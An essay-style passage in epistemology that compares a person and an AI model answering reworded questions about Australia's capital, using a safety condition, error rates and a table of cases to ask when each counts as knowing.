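Suppose that Nadia and a model both say that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and that we know how each would have answered 100 equivalent rewordings of the question, 60 plain and 40 convoluted. Each would have said "Sydney" in response to five of them, so both have a right-to-wrong rate of 5 per cent. For these rewordings, the middle standard allows no false beliefs under the 60 plain ones and at most ten overall, not counting misreadings that a follow-up question would correct.

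| Nadia's five errors | The model's five errors | Who knows? |
|---|---|---|
| Convoluted wordings, and she stands by them | Convoluted wordings, and it stands by them | Both |
| Convoluted wordings, and she corrects them | Plain wordings, and it stands by them | Only Nadia |
| Plain wordings, and she stands by them | Convoluted wordings, and it corrects them | Only the model |
| Plain wordings, and she stands by them | Plain wordings, and it stands by them | Neither |

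The rate alone therefore doesn't settle the verdict. In the second row, Nadia knows and the model doesn't, and the safety condition explains why without any special rule for machines. Her errors were misreadings of strange questions, while the model believed something false after an ordinary one. The third row reverses the verdicts for the same reason. (All of this assumes that the model has beliefs.)

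If we add the other differences to the first row, so that the model is indifferent to the truth and Nadia cares about it, her belief is still no safer than the model's, because both would have gone wrong equally often in the same circumstances. A theory that requires intellectual virtue for knowledge could imply that only she knows, but it would imply this even if the model had made no errors.

Suppose next that the five wordings misled Nadia because each contained a false hint that the capital is on the coast, and misled the model because each contained a spelling mistake. Nadia's wrong answers then have a different basis from her right one, so they don't count against her belief. The model's wrong answers do count, but there are only five in 100, and none came from a plain wording. Both therefore pass, though Nadia's belief is safer. But if we count a question with a small spelling mistake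 as plain, which seems reasonable, the model fails.

Finally, suppose that a million people ask the model, each using one of the 100 wordings at random. About 50,000 of them will be told "Sydney". If Nadia only answers her friends, she will mislead hardly anyone. This gives us good reason to correct the model first and to put a warning on its answers. But the number of people who ask doesn't affect whether the model knows the capital, because it gives the wrong answer to the same five wordings however many people use it.

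In practice nobody can see how Nadia or the model would have answered all 100 questions, so it is reasonable to require different amounts of evidence about each. If Nadia answers two or three plain questions correctly, we can be fairly sure of the rest, because we know how people usually remember capital cities. Two or three correct answers tell us less about a model, since an odd spelling or a different order of options might still change its answer. We can therefore ask for more evidence that a model's belief is safe without requiring the belief to be any safer. How much more depends on the model. Someone who has already tested a model on thousands of reworded questions may need less further evidence about it than about a stranger.
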